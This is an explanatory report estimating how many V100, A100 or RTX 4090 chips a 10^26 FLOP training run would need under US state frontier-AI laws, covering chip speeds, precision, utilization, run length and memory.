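# Can a 10^26 FLOP training run be done on A100s, V100s or consumer GPUs?

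## What 10^26 FLOP means and which chips are in question

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to train an AI model. It is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that place duties on developers whose models took more than 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train. A run of that size normally requires a very large number of recent data-centre chips. But many older chips are still in use, and the fastest gaming cards match some of those older chips in raw speed. Anyone who writes or enforces rules about large training runs needs to know whether enough older chips or gaming cards together could complete one.

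### How a training run adds up

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a text. The text is split into tokens, each roughly a short word. Training repeats one step a very large number of times.

In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of tokens through the model and compare its predictions with the actual next tokens. In the backward pass, they work backward from the error to compute a gradient for every weight, a number that gives the direction and strength of that weight's effect on the error. In the update, the chips combine their gradients for the whole batch and shift each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. In ordinary training, no chip can start the next step until the gradients are combined, so training speed depends on the connections between chips as well as on how fast the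 chips compute.

Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication, which makes it easy to count. In the forward pass each weight meets each token once, for one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass has to produce gradients for the weights and also for the intermediate values that the layer below needs, and each of those jobs costs about as much as the forward pass. That adds 4 more. The update takes only a few operations per weight for a batch that may hold millions of tokens, so it hardly registers. Hence the rule of thumb:

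training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a convenient check. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is also the estimate of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large public database of training compute. To reach 10^26, the same model would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. A model with a trillion parameters would get there with about 17 trillion. (Some models send each token through only part of their weights. For those, the formula takes only the weights that each token passes through.)

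FLOP is an amount and FLOP/s is a speed, and people mix them up constantly. The H100, NVIDIA's data-centre chip of 2022, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). A single H100 at that speed would need around 3,200 years to do 10^26 FLOP. Real chips don't hold their peak either. Epoch AI puts machine-learning training at somewhere between 20% and 70% of it, depending on the size of the model and how the developer divides it among chips. The share of peak that a fleet turns into useful training work over the whole run is its utilization, so:

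training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds

A LessWrong discussion titled *My picture of the present in AI* includes an informal estimate for a leading company's newest models. About 200,000 H100s doing 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization for three months would complete about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, thirteen times the 10^26 threshold.

### Where the threshold comes from

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, brought the 10^26 figure into American policy. It required companies to notify the federal government of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to show how they had tested them. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, as Jack Clark explained at the time in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

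The Illinois threshold mirrors the one in the order, according to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, and California and New York use the same figure. California's SB 53 came first and has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

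Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The act uses the same 10^26 threshold and adds an annual audit by an independent third party, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*.

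Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads these laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which includes practically every major developer. It also notes that a more recent federal order, which set up a voluntary regime for frontier models, contains no compute figure and leaves the matter to the director of the National Security Agency.

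The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries "systemic risk", and the developer must assess and mitigate that risk and report serious incidents. Any fleet able to do a 10^26 run in 100 days could pass the European threshold in ten days.

### What counts towards the total

A frontier model is a foundation model, meaning one trained on broad data that can serve many tasks, whose training took more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". This definition is almost word for word the same in AGORA's copy of the California act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed bill (a version from before signature) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The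 total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training software rewards the good attempts.

So pretraining, the long first run, need not reach 10^26 FLOP by itself. A developer who uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning exceeds 10^26 in total.

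None of the three texts mentions precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Chips do 16-bit arithmetic faster than 32-bit, and 8-bit faster still, but with coarser numbers. As the texts are worded, an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 32-bit one. Switching precision doesn't change the total for a given model and training text, because the number of multiplications stays the same, but it does change how long the run takes. An H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, whereas its 2020 predecessor, the A100, has no 8-bit floating-point mode, as Clark notes, and so has to use 16-bit.

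It is less clear whether the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model, counts toward the threshold. Generating it can take a lot of compute. The state definitions don't mention it, and a developer could reasonably argue that it isn't part of "the original training run". Recital 111 of the EU's act, however, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, along with pre-training and fine-tuning. The difference matters for older hardware because small groups of chips can generate synthetic text with little traffic between groups, so a fleet with poor links could do this work much more easily than pre-training.

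Smaller companies have fewer duties but aren't exempt. In all three states, a "large frontier developer" is one with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates, and only these companies must publish and follow a full safety framework. A smaller company that trained a 10^26 FLOP model on second-hand chips would still be a frontier developer. In California, it would have to publish a transparency report when it released the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. The California and New York definitions also cover anyone who has started training and intends to pass the 10^26 FLOP threshold.

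The 10^26 threshold may change, because from 1 January 2027 California's Department of Technology must review the definition every year and recommend updates to keep it in line with frontier models.

### Which models have crossed it

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders estimate it. If a company has disclosed its hardware and training time, or the size of its model and data, the arithmetic above gives a decent estimate. If it hasn't, Epoch AI often infers compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

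Epoch AI's table of models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries, the latest from mid-2025, and only two have estimates above 10^26. One is Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025 and which Epoch AI regards as the first model above 10^26. The other is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but Epoch AI's range for it is 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, so it may fall below 10^26. A later Epoch AI summary names Grok 4 as the largest known run. Only informal figures exist for 2026 models. For example, the LessWrong piece *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 "probably" at 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

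| Model | Estimated training compute | Who estimates it, and how firmly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, "speculative" |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Epoch AI, "high-precision" |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 1.3 × 10^27 | *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, informal |

The true list is almost certainly longer. Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP and labels the figure "low-precision". Its training compute would exceed 10^26 FLOP if the true figure were 2.2 times as large. Several other large models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no compute figure in the table.

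The number of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is uncertain. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected from past trends that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario, 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. In 2026, Crowell & Moring still counted "only a handful". The count may have grown more slowly partly because the leading labs put much of their money into better training recipes instead of ever larger pretraining runs, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes. Epoch AI's projection also counts a model and its later post-trained variants as one model, which a regulator might not do.

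For assessing old chips, the gap between the threshold and the largest current runs matters more than the exact FLOP count. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If the informal estimates are right, the largest runs of 2026 already use more than ten times 10^26 FLOP. Someone using older chips would need to match what xAI did in early 2025, which is much easier than matching the newest models.

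### The chips

The V100 (2017) and A100 (2020) are NVIDIA data-centre chips. They count as legacy chips because they came out before any government considered asking for governance features in them. The RTX 3090, 4090 and 5090 are consumer GPUs, graphics cards that NVIDIA sells to gamers. The table also includes the H100, for scale, and Rubin, NVIDIA's 2026 data-centre chip.

| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Fastest link to other chips (GB/s) | Power (W) |
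|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 125 | 16 or 32 | 900 | 300 (NVLink) | 300 |
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 40 or 80 | 1,555 or 2,039 | 600 (NVLink) | 400 |
| RTX 3090 (2020) | 142 | 24 | 936 | 113 (NVLink, pairs only) | 350 |
| RTX 4090 (2022) | 330 | 24 | 1,008 | 64 (PCIe 4.0) | 450 |
| RTX 5090 (2025) | 419 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 (PCIe 5.0) | 575 |
| H100 (2022) | 990 | 80 | 3,350 | 900 (NVLink) | 700 |
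| Rubin (2026) | about 4,000 | 288 | about 22,000 | 3,600 (NVLink) | about 2,000 |

One TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP per second. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. Link speeds are totals for both directions. The data-centre rows describe the versions that plug into multi-chip server boards. All figures are NVIDIA's published maximums, except that the Rubin row is rounded and its power draw comes from press reports.

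All the speeds here are "dense", meaning they don't assume the chip can skip multiplications by zero. NVIDIA's data-centre chips since the A100 can do so when the zeros follow a fixed pattern, and data sheets often print the doubled, "sparse" speed that results, but training seldom benefits. Clark therefore halves the H100's advertised 8-bit figure from 3,958 to 1,979 TFLOP/s, and remarks that nobody could learn this from the data sheet. Comparing one chip's sparse figure with another's dense one introduces a factor-of-two error.

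The RTX 4090 has a slightly higher peak speed than the A100, which cost several times as much. Older data-centre chips also have more memory bandwidth relative to their speed than newer ones. A V100 can read about 7 bytes from memory for every thousand operations at peak, and an H100 about 3.4. This is because the speed of machine-learning chips has doubled roughly every 2.3 years, while their memory bandwidth has doubled only every four, on Epoch AI's figures. The RTX 4090 and 5090 also have an 8-bit floating-point mode, which the V100, A100 and RTX 3090 lack, so in principle they could do a run in half the time that their 16-bit speeds imply.

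The gaming cards have slower links between chips. The RTX 4090 lacks NVLink, NVIDIA's own connection between chips in the same server, so its traffic goes through PCIe, the ordinary slot on a computer's main board, at about a tenth of the A100's rate. It also has less than a third of the memory of the larger A100. People usually compare chips by peak speed, which reflects neither weakness, and they often do so in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the amount of hardware whose peak 16-bit FLOP/s equals that of one H100. An A100 is 0.32 H100-equivalents, an RTX 4090 is 0.33 and a V100 is 0.13.

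Regulators care because the state laws apply whatever chips a developer uses, while the ways to detect a large run mostly depend on hardware. Export controls and proposals to register large clusters cover chips by type or speed, and governance features built into hardware can only go into chips that haven't been made yet. If 10^26 FLOP is practical on A100s, a scheme that covers only H100s and faster chips would miss those runs. Extending the scheme to gaming cards would burden millions of ordinary owners, and it would detect no additional runs if training at that scale is impractical on those cards.

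At 30% utilization, a 10^26 FLOP training run would take 100 days on about 124,000 A100s, 309,000 V100s or 117,000 RTX 4090s. Whether such a fleet could sustain 30% utilization depends on the chips' memory, interconnect and failure rates.

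## How many chips the run would need

Rearranging the formula for training compute gives the size of the fleet:

chips = training compute ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds)

An A100 has a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s. At 30% utilization, it does about 94 trillion FLOP of useful training work per second. Over 100 days (8.64 million seconds), one chip would complete about 8.1 × 10^20 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 124,000 A100s. The table shows the same calculation for the other chips and for a run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly where informal estimates put the largest models of 2026.

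| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (TFLOP/s) | FLOP per chip in 100 days at 30% | Chips for 10^26 | Chips for 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 125 | 3.2 × 10^20 | 309,000 | 3.1 million |
| A100 | 312 | 8.1 × 10^20 | 124,000 | 1.2 million |
| RTX 4090 | 330 | 8.6 × 10^20 | 117,000 | 1.2 million |
| H100 | 990 | 2.6 × 10^21 | 39,000 | 390,000 |
| Rubin | about 4,000 | 1.0 × 10^22 | 9,600 | 96,000 |

The V100, A100 and RTX 4090 fleets in the 10^26 column are the reference fleets. They are not minimums, since a smaller fleet can reach 10^26 FLOP by running for longer.

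At 30% utilization, 10^26 FLOP takes about 12.4 million A100-days, 30.9 million V100-days or 11.7 million RTX 4090-days. Dividing by the number of chips gives the length of the run, so 50,000 A100s would need about 247 days. Adding 100,000 V100s would cut that to about 137 days, but only if the software gave each chip work in proportion to its speed. Otherwise the A100s would finish their part of every step early and wait for the V100s.

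The number of old chips needed to match one new chip grows with each generation. It takes about eight V100s to replace an H100 and 32 to replace a Rubin. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the 16-bit speed of these chips doubled every 1.43 years. Epoch AI's estimate is slower, at 2.3 years, partly because it covers a broader mix of makers and types of chip. At the faster rate, a fleet of fixed size loses about 40% of its speed relative to new chips every year, even if no chips break.

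### Which peak speed belongs in the formula

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations it can do per clock cycle multiplied by the number of cycles per second. The V100 has 640 tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, according to NVIDIA's data sheet (2019). Each core does 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle, as Del Sozzo and colleagues describe. Together the cores do 81,920 FLOP per cycle. At about 1.53 billion cycles per second, that gives a peak of 125 TFLOP/s, which software cannot exceed.

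NVIDIA sold the V100 in three versions, with peaks of 112, 125 and 130 TFLOP/s. A 100-day run would need 344,000 chips of the slowest version or 297,000 of the fastest. This difference is small compared with the correction needed for gaming cards.

Each number that a matrix multiplication produces in a large language model is a sum of thousands of products. The chip multiplies pairs of 16-bit numbers and adds each product to a running total, which it can keep in either 16 or 32 bits. In a specification, "acc fp32" means the 32-bit total, according to an answer in *Rtx 5090 Peak BF16 Tensor TFLOPS*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum. A 16-bit total soon loses small contributions. In FP16, a 16-bit format, adding 1 to a total of 2,048 leaves it at 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049.

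The RTX 4090 reaches 330 TFLOP/s only with 16-bit totals. *RTX 4090*, a specification page from the rental marketplace Vast.ai, lists a peak of 165 TFLOP/s with 32-bit totals and the same peak in BF16, the 16-bit format that most developers now prefer for training. BF16 has fewer digits than a 32-bit number but covers the same range of sizes, so very small gradients don't round to zero. The newer RTX 5090 also drops by about half, from 419 TFLOP/s with 16-bit totals to 209 with 32-bit totals.

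Data-centre chips don't slow down in this way. NVIDIA (2021) lists 312 TFLOP/s for the A100 in both FP16 and BF16, and the V100's tensor cores run at the same rate whether they add into a 16-bit or a 32-bit total. So the RTX 4090 loses its apparent parity with the A100 in BF16, the format that developers would normally choose, and the fleet would have to grow from 117,000 cards to about 234,000.

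The V100's tensor cores don't support BF16, and its ordinary 32-bit speed is only 15.7 TFLOP/s, an eighth of its 16-bit peak. It therefore has to train in FP16, whose narrower range means that small gradients can round to zero. The usual remedy is to multiply the loss by a large factor before the backward pass and divide the gradients by the same factor afterwards. This barely slows training, but on a very large model it's one more thing that can destabilise the run.

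### 8-bit arithmetic

The RTX 4090 gets some of this back if it trains in 8-bit floating point (FP8). Multiplying 8-bit numbers takes simpler circuits than multiplying 16-bit ones, so a chip built for it can do more multiplications per cycle. Each number also takes half the space, which halves the traffic to and from memory. NVIDIA says the RTX 40 series has the same 8-bit engine as the H100. In FP8, the RTX 4090's peak rises to 661 TFLOP/s, even when it adds up the products in 32-bit precision.

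If every operation ran in 8 bits, the run would need about 19,500 H100s instead of 39,000, or about 58,000 RTX 4090s instead of 117,000. Real runs need more chips than that, because developers keep a high-precision master copy of the weights and usually leave the most sensitive layers in 16 bits. They keep the master copy because each update is so small that it would often not change an 8-bit weight at all. DeepSeek trained V3 this way in 2024 on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. That run showed that 8-bit training works on a large language model, though at a few per cent of 10^26 FLOP.

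If a developer does four fifths of the arithmetic in 8 bits and the rest in BF16, the run needs about 23,000 H100s or 93,000 RTX 4090s. The RTX 4090 count is this high because the card does BF16 arithmetic at 165 TFLOP/s, so the BF16 fifth takes as long as all the 8-bit work. Faster arithmetic also tends to lower utilization, because the chip spends more of its time waiting for data. The reference fleet of 117,000 RTX 4090s is therefore a fair middle figure, too low for a run in plain BF16 and somewhat high for a good 8-bit run.

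This trade isn't possible on the V100 or A100. An NVIDIA slide deck (2021) lists FP16 as the only format for the V100's tensor cores. Software could store weights in 8 bits on a V100, but it would have to convert them to 16 bits before multiplying, so the multiplication would be no faster. The A100 has an 8-bit mode that peaks at 624 trillion operations per second, but it works only on integers.

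An 8-bit integer can take 256 evenly spaced values, but the gradients in a training run vary in size by many orders of magnitude. If the spacing suits the largest gradients, most of the small ones round to zero. Floating-point formats avoid this because their values are closer together near zero. Integers work well for running a finished model because the developer can measure the range of each layer in advance. Researchers have trained small networks in 8-bit integers, but no run near the size of GPT-3 is known to have used them. If the method worked at scale, the A100 fleet would halve to about 62,000 chips, so the A100's lack of FP8 is a strong practical limit but not an absolute one.

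### What 30% utilization already includes

Large training runs achieve close to 30% of their chips' peak speed. Chips wait for their own memory and for results from other chips, and some steps in a language model don't use the matrix circuits at all. Engineers also stop the run to save the model's state or replace failed machines, and they sometimes go back to an earlier saved copy when training goes wrong.

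Llama 3.1 405B provides a check on utilization. Meta reported using about 30.8 million H100-hours to train it. At peak 16-bit speed, those hours would yield 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The training compute was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so utilization was about 35%. Meta had an experienced team, modern chips and a purpose-built network.

OpenAI seems to have had lower utilization on V100s. The usual figures for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, are 10,000 V100s for about 15 days, which works out to roughly 20%. Training software has improved since then, and 30% on V100s is plausible today, but that would be one and a half times what the best-documented large V100 run achieved.

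The 30% figure already includes the ordinary losses of a well-run cluster. To avoid counting those twice, an assessor should subtract only the extra losses of an old or improvised fleet, such as those from unusually slow links or unusually frequent breakdowns.

The next table shows how the three fleets change with utilization and with the length of the run.

| Utilization and length | V100s | A100s | RTX 4090s |
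|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 100 days | 463,000 | 185,000 | 175,000 |
| 30%, 100 days | 309,000 | 124,000 | 117,000 |
| 40%, 100 days | 231,000 | 93,000 | 88,000 |
| 50%, 100 days | 185,000 | 74,000 | 70,000 |
| 30%, 90 days | 343,000 | 137,000 | 130,000 |
| 30%, 180 days | 171,000 | 69,000 | 65,000 |
| 30%, one year | 85,000 | 34,000 | 32,000 |
| 30%, two years | 42,000 | 17,000 | 16,000 |

Raising utilization from 20% to 50% cuts the number of chips needed by a factor of 2.5, while extending the run from three months to two years cuts it by a factor of eight. The assumed length of the run therefore needs the most justification. Judging whether a fleet could pass 10^26 FLOP requires an estimate of how long its owner would wait, as well as a chip count.

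### How long a run can last

The Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the fastest in the world when it opened in 2018, had 27,648 V100s with a combined 16-bit peak of about 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. It would have needed about 3.1 years to perform 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilization, or about 1.8 years at 50%. Finishing in 100 days at 30% utilization would take about eleven Summits. Oak Ridge switched the machine off in late 2024 after about six years, which was enough time for nearly two runs at 30% utilization if scientists had used it for nothing else.

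No physical law rules out a three-year run, but there is an economic argument against one. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, consider a developer with a fixed budget who wants the largest possible model by a deadline T and has to choose a starting date S. Starting later buys better chips but leaves less time to use them. If the compute that a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year, the total compute per dollar is

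H₀ × e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the compute per dollar per year at the outset. The first part grows as the developer waits and the second shrinks. The product is largest when T − S = 1/g, so the best length for a run is one divided by the yearly growth rate. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues put g at 0.281 for hardware, which gives about 3.6 years.

Better algorithms shorten the best run length, because a developer fixes much of the training recipe at the start and a long run locks in old methods. Adding a growth rate of 0.541 for algorithms to the one for hardware reduces the best length to 1.2 years. Growing budgets give another reason to wait, and they reduce it to 6.5 months if the developer can't add chips during the run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the developer does add chips during the run, and the best length is then 10.2 months.

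Epoch AI now estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and hardware price-performance by a factor of 1.35, which gives a best length of 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. It also found that training time for the largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. On that trend, runs would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029.

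Developers' past behavior doesn't fit this theory very well. In a set of 95 training runs with known lengths, the longest took six months, which is consistent with all of these limits. But the average run used a GPU that was about two and a half years out of date, or about three years for runs above 10^20 FLOP. There was no sign that developers who got more computing power per dollar chose shorter runs, though the theory predicts they would. Members of EleutherAI, an open research group that trains language models, said they didn't plan around compute per dollar because hardware improves in jumps that are hard to foresee.

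Two of the theory's assumptions look wrong. First, a new generation of chips arrives only every year or two, so a developer who delays a three-month run by a few weeks usually ends up with the same chips. Second, chips go on working after the run ends, but the theory counts their whole price as a cost of a single model. Developers probably think more about how much the model is still improving and how many customers they lose by releasing it late. Those concerns also favour short runs, so a limit of around a year may hold even if the theory's reasoning is wrong. Developers also habitually train on chips two or three years out of date, so using an older fleet is not unusual.

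The theory also needs changing for someone who already owns the old chips, because waiting doesn't make A100s any faster and the only gain from delay is better algorithms. The best run length is then about 11 months using Epoch AI's newer figure for algorithmic progress alone, or about 22 months using the slower 2022 figure. At 30% utilization, an 11-month run would take about 37,000 A100s or 93,000 V100s, less than a third of the reference fleets.

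A government, or a company that doesn't compete at the frontier, might accept an even longer run, but its model would be less competitive by the time it was finished. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a developer who started at the end of a two-year, 10^26 FLOP run could match its result with a ninth of the compute, or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The model from the two-year run would still be a frontier model under the state laws, because their definition depends on the number of operations, regardless of how well the developer used them.

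### The largest known runs on old chips

No known training run on V100s, A100s or gaming cards has come close to 10^26 FLOP. The largest well-documented run on V100s is GPT-3. OpenAI trained its 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP by the rule of thumb from the last section. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 320 runs of that size.

The A100 has come much closer to 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. *Introducing the distributed training interactive simulator* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2024) puts the cluster at around 20,000 A100s, and other accounts say 25,000. OpenAI has never confirmed any of these numbers, and Epoch AI labels its estimate "low-precision". By the formula, 25,000 A100s at 30% utilization would finish 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 104 days, and 20,000 would take 130.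 The numbers are therefore consistent with each other, but this is weak evidence for them because Epoch AI calculated its estimate from the hardware and the training time.

| Run | Chips | Training compute (FLOP) | Shortfall from 10^26 | Time for the same chips to reach 10^26 at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | about 10,000 V100s | 3.2 × 10^23 | about 320 times | 8.5 years |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 20,000 to 25,000 A100s, unconfirmed | about 2.1 × 10^25 | about 5 times | 16 to 20 months |

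OpenAI may have trained later models on A100s too, but it hasn't said which chips it used for GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4o. Epoch AI's table lists GPT-4 Turbo at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10^25. Even if OpenAI trained GPT-4o entirely on A100s, a 10^26 FLOP run would still be 2.6 times larger than the largest A100 run.

A 10^26 run on V100s would need 31 times as many chips as GPT-3 used, each running for nearly seven times as long, so GPT-3's training run is little evidence of whether it would work. The reference A100 fleet would be five or six times the size of GPT-4's cluster and would run for about as long. That is a big extrapolation, but AI companies have made bigger ones from one generation of model to the next. The building would also have to be bigger. According to Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputers, the A100 machine behind the model that became ChatGPT took up an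 entire standard Microsoft data centre.

The absence of larger runs on old chips doesn't prove that such runs are impossible. By the time any company was ready to spend 10^26 FLOP on one model, it could buy H100s, and a third as many chips is much easier to house and connect. Developers' preference for newer chips when they had a choice doesn't show what an organisation that can't buy them could do with older ones.

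Erdil and Besiroglu, working at Epoch AI, built a simulator that takes a chip's speed, memory and links and searches for the most efficient way to divide a training run among many copies of it. They tested the GTX 580, a gaming card with 3 GB of memory and a peak of 1.6 TFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic. Two of these cards trained the image-recognition network AlexNet in 2012. In the simulation, the largest run that GTX 580s could complete in three months while staying above 80% of their best achievable utilization was 10^26 FLOP.

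That run would take about 16.8 million cards under the simulator's best plan, which splits the batch of text 1,024 ways, the model's layers 32 ways and the matrices within each layer 512 ways. Dividing 10^26 FLOP by the cards' peak output over the run gives a utilization of about 50%, well above the reference fleets' 30%. At 30% utilization, a 100-day run would need about 24 million cards.

The simulation assumes ideal conditions. Erdil and Besiroglu guessed some of the card's properties, including the delays on its links, and left out cost. In a real fleet of 16 million cards, some would be failing at any moment. Still, the simulation weakens any claim that older chips can't reach 10^26 FLOP simply because each one is slow. A V100 is about 80 times as fast as a GTX 580 in its best training mode and has at least five times the memory.

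## Whether the model fits in the chips' memory

The chips have to keep the whole model in memory while they train it, along with several other numbers for every weight. The memory this takes depends on the size of the model, which the 10^26 threshold doesn't fix. A developer could use 10^26 FLOP to train a small model on a lot of text or a large model on much less.

### How big the model would be

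Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, looked for the split that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute. They trained over 400 language models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted the loss (the error in predicting the next token) with

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The other two terms are the penalties for too small a model and too little text. Compute is about 6ND, so with a fixed budget a larger model means less text, and one penalty falls as the other rises.

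The two exponents came out nearly equal. When they are equal, the best number of tokens per parameter is (B/A)^(1/α) at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works backwards from the usual 20 tokens per parameter and finds that, with exponents of about 0.35, B has to be about 2.85 times A. The 20-token figure is known as the Chinchilla rule, after the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their result. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher, which was four times larger and trained with the same compute.

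Training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes 120N² FLOP, so a 10^26 FLOP run would train about 0.91 trillion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues project a similar size, a trillion parameters at 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. That model would be about 60 times larger than any in their fit, and they warn that they may be overestimating the best size for large budgets.

A model moderately larger or smaller than the best size has only slightly higher loss. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) fits a curve to the Chinchilla results in which training on τ tokens per parameter raises the loss by a fraction of 0.023 × (ln √(20/τ))². At 100 tokens per parameter, the loss is about 1.5% higher than at the optimal 20. A 10^26 FLOP run at that ratio would train a model of about 410 billion parameters, about the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and would need less than half the memory of a run at 20 tokens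 per parameter.

Developers often use far more tokens per parameter, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 1,900 per parameter. At that ratio, a 10^26 FLOP run would train a model of only 94 billion parameters, but it would take 178 trillion tokens, over eleven times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. All of these models would pass the legal threshold. The 0.91-trillion-parameter model is therefore a fairly hard case for memory, and a developer whose cards have little memory has some room to choose a smaller model.

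### What the chips have to hold

*ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) adds up the memory that training takes for each parameter, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and Adam, a widely used optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates). Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

| What the chips store | Bytes per parameter |
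|---|---|
| Weights, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Gradients, in 16 bits | 2 |
| Master copy of the weights, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of the gradient, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Running average of the squared gradient, in 32 bits | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

At 16 bytes each, 0.91 trillion parameters take up about 14.6 TB. No single chip has close to that much memory, so a group of chips has to split the weights. Each group holds one copy of the model, and a large fleet trains many copies side by side on different text. The table gives the smallest possible group for each chip.

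| Chip | Chips per model copy | Copies that would fit in the 10^26 fleet | Memory per unit of speed (GB per TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, 80 GB | 183 | 680 | 0.26 |
| A100, 40 GB | 365 | 340 | 0.13 |
| V100, 32 GB | 457 | 680 | 0.26 |
| V100, 16 GB | 913 | 340 | 0.13 |
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | 609 | 190 | 0.07 |
| H100, 80 GB | 183 | 210 | 0.08 |

Every fleet has enough total memory for at least 190 copies of the model. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated that a trillion-parameter model would fit on 1,024 V100s, using half of each chip's 32 GB. At 30% utilization, those 1,024 chips would need more than 80 years to do 10^26 FLOP, so any fleet fast enough to finish in a reasonable time has far more memory than one copy needs.

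The last column shows that the 80 GB A100 and the 32 GB V100 each have about three times as much memory for their speed as the H100. The RTX 4090 is about level with the H100, or has nearly twice its ratio in BF16, where the card runs at half speed. But each RTX 4090 has much less memory than an H100. A copy of the model needs 183 H100s or more than three times as many RTX 4090s, so a lot of traffic that would stay inside an H100 has to travel between gaming cards.

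### Activations

The backward pass needs most of the intermediate values from the forward pass, which are called activations. They come on top of the 16 bytes per parameter. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, give the memory for one layer as

s × b × h × (34 + 5as/h) bytes

Here, s is the number of tokens in a sequence, b is the number of sequences the chips process at once, h is the number of values that represent each token, and a is the number of attention heads, the units that compare tokens with each other. The trillion-parameter test model had 128 layers, with h = 25,600 and a = 160, and processed sequences of 2,048 tokens. One sequence produces about 5 GB of activations per layer, or about 660 GB across all layers.

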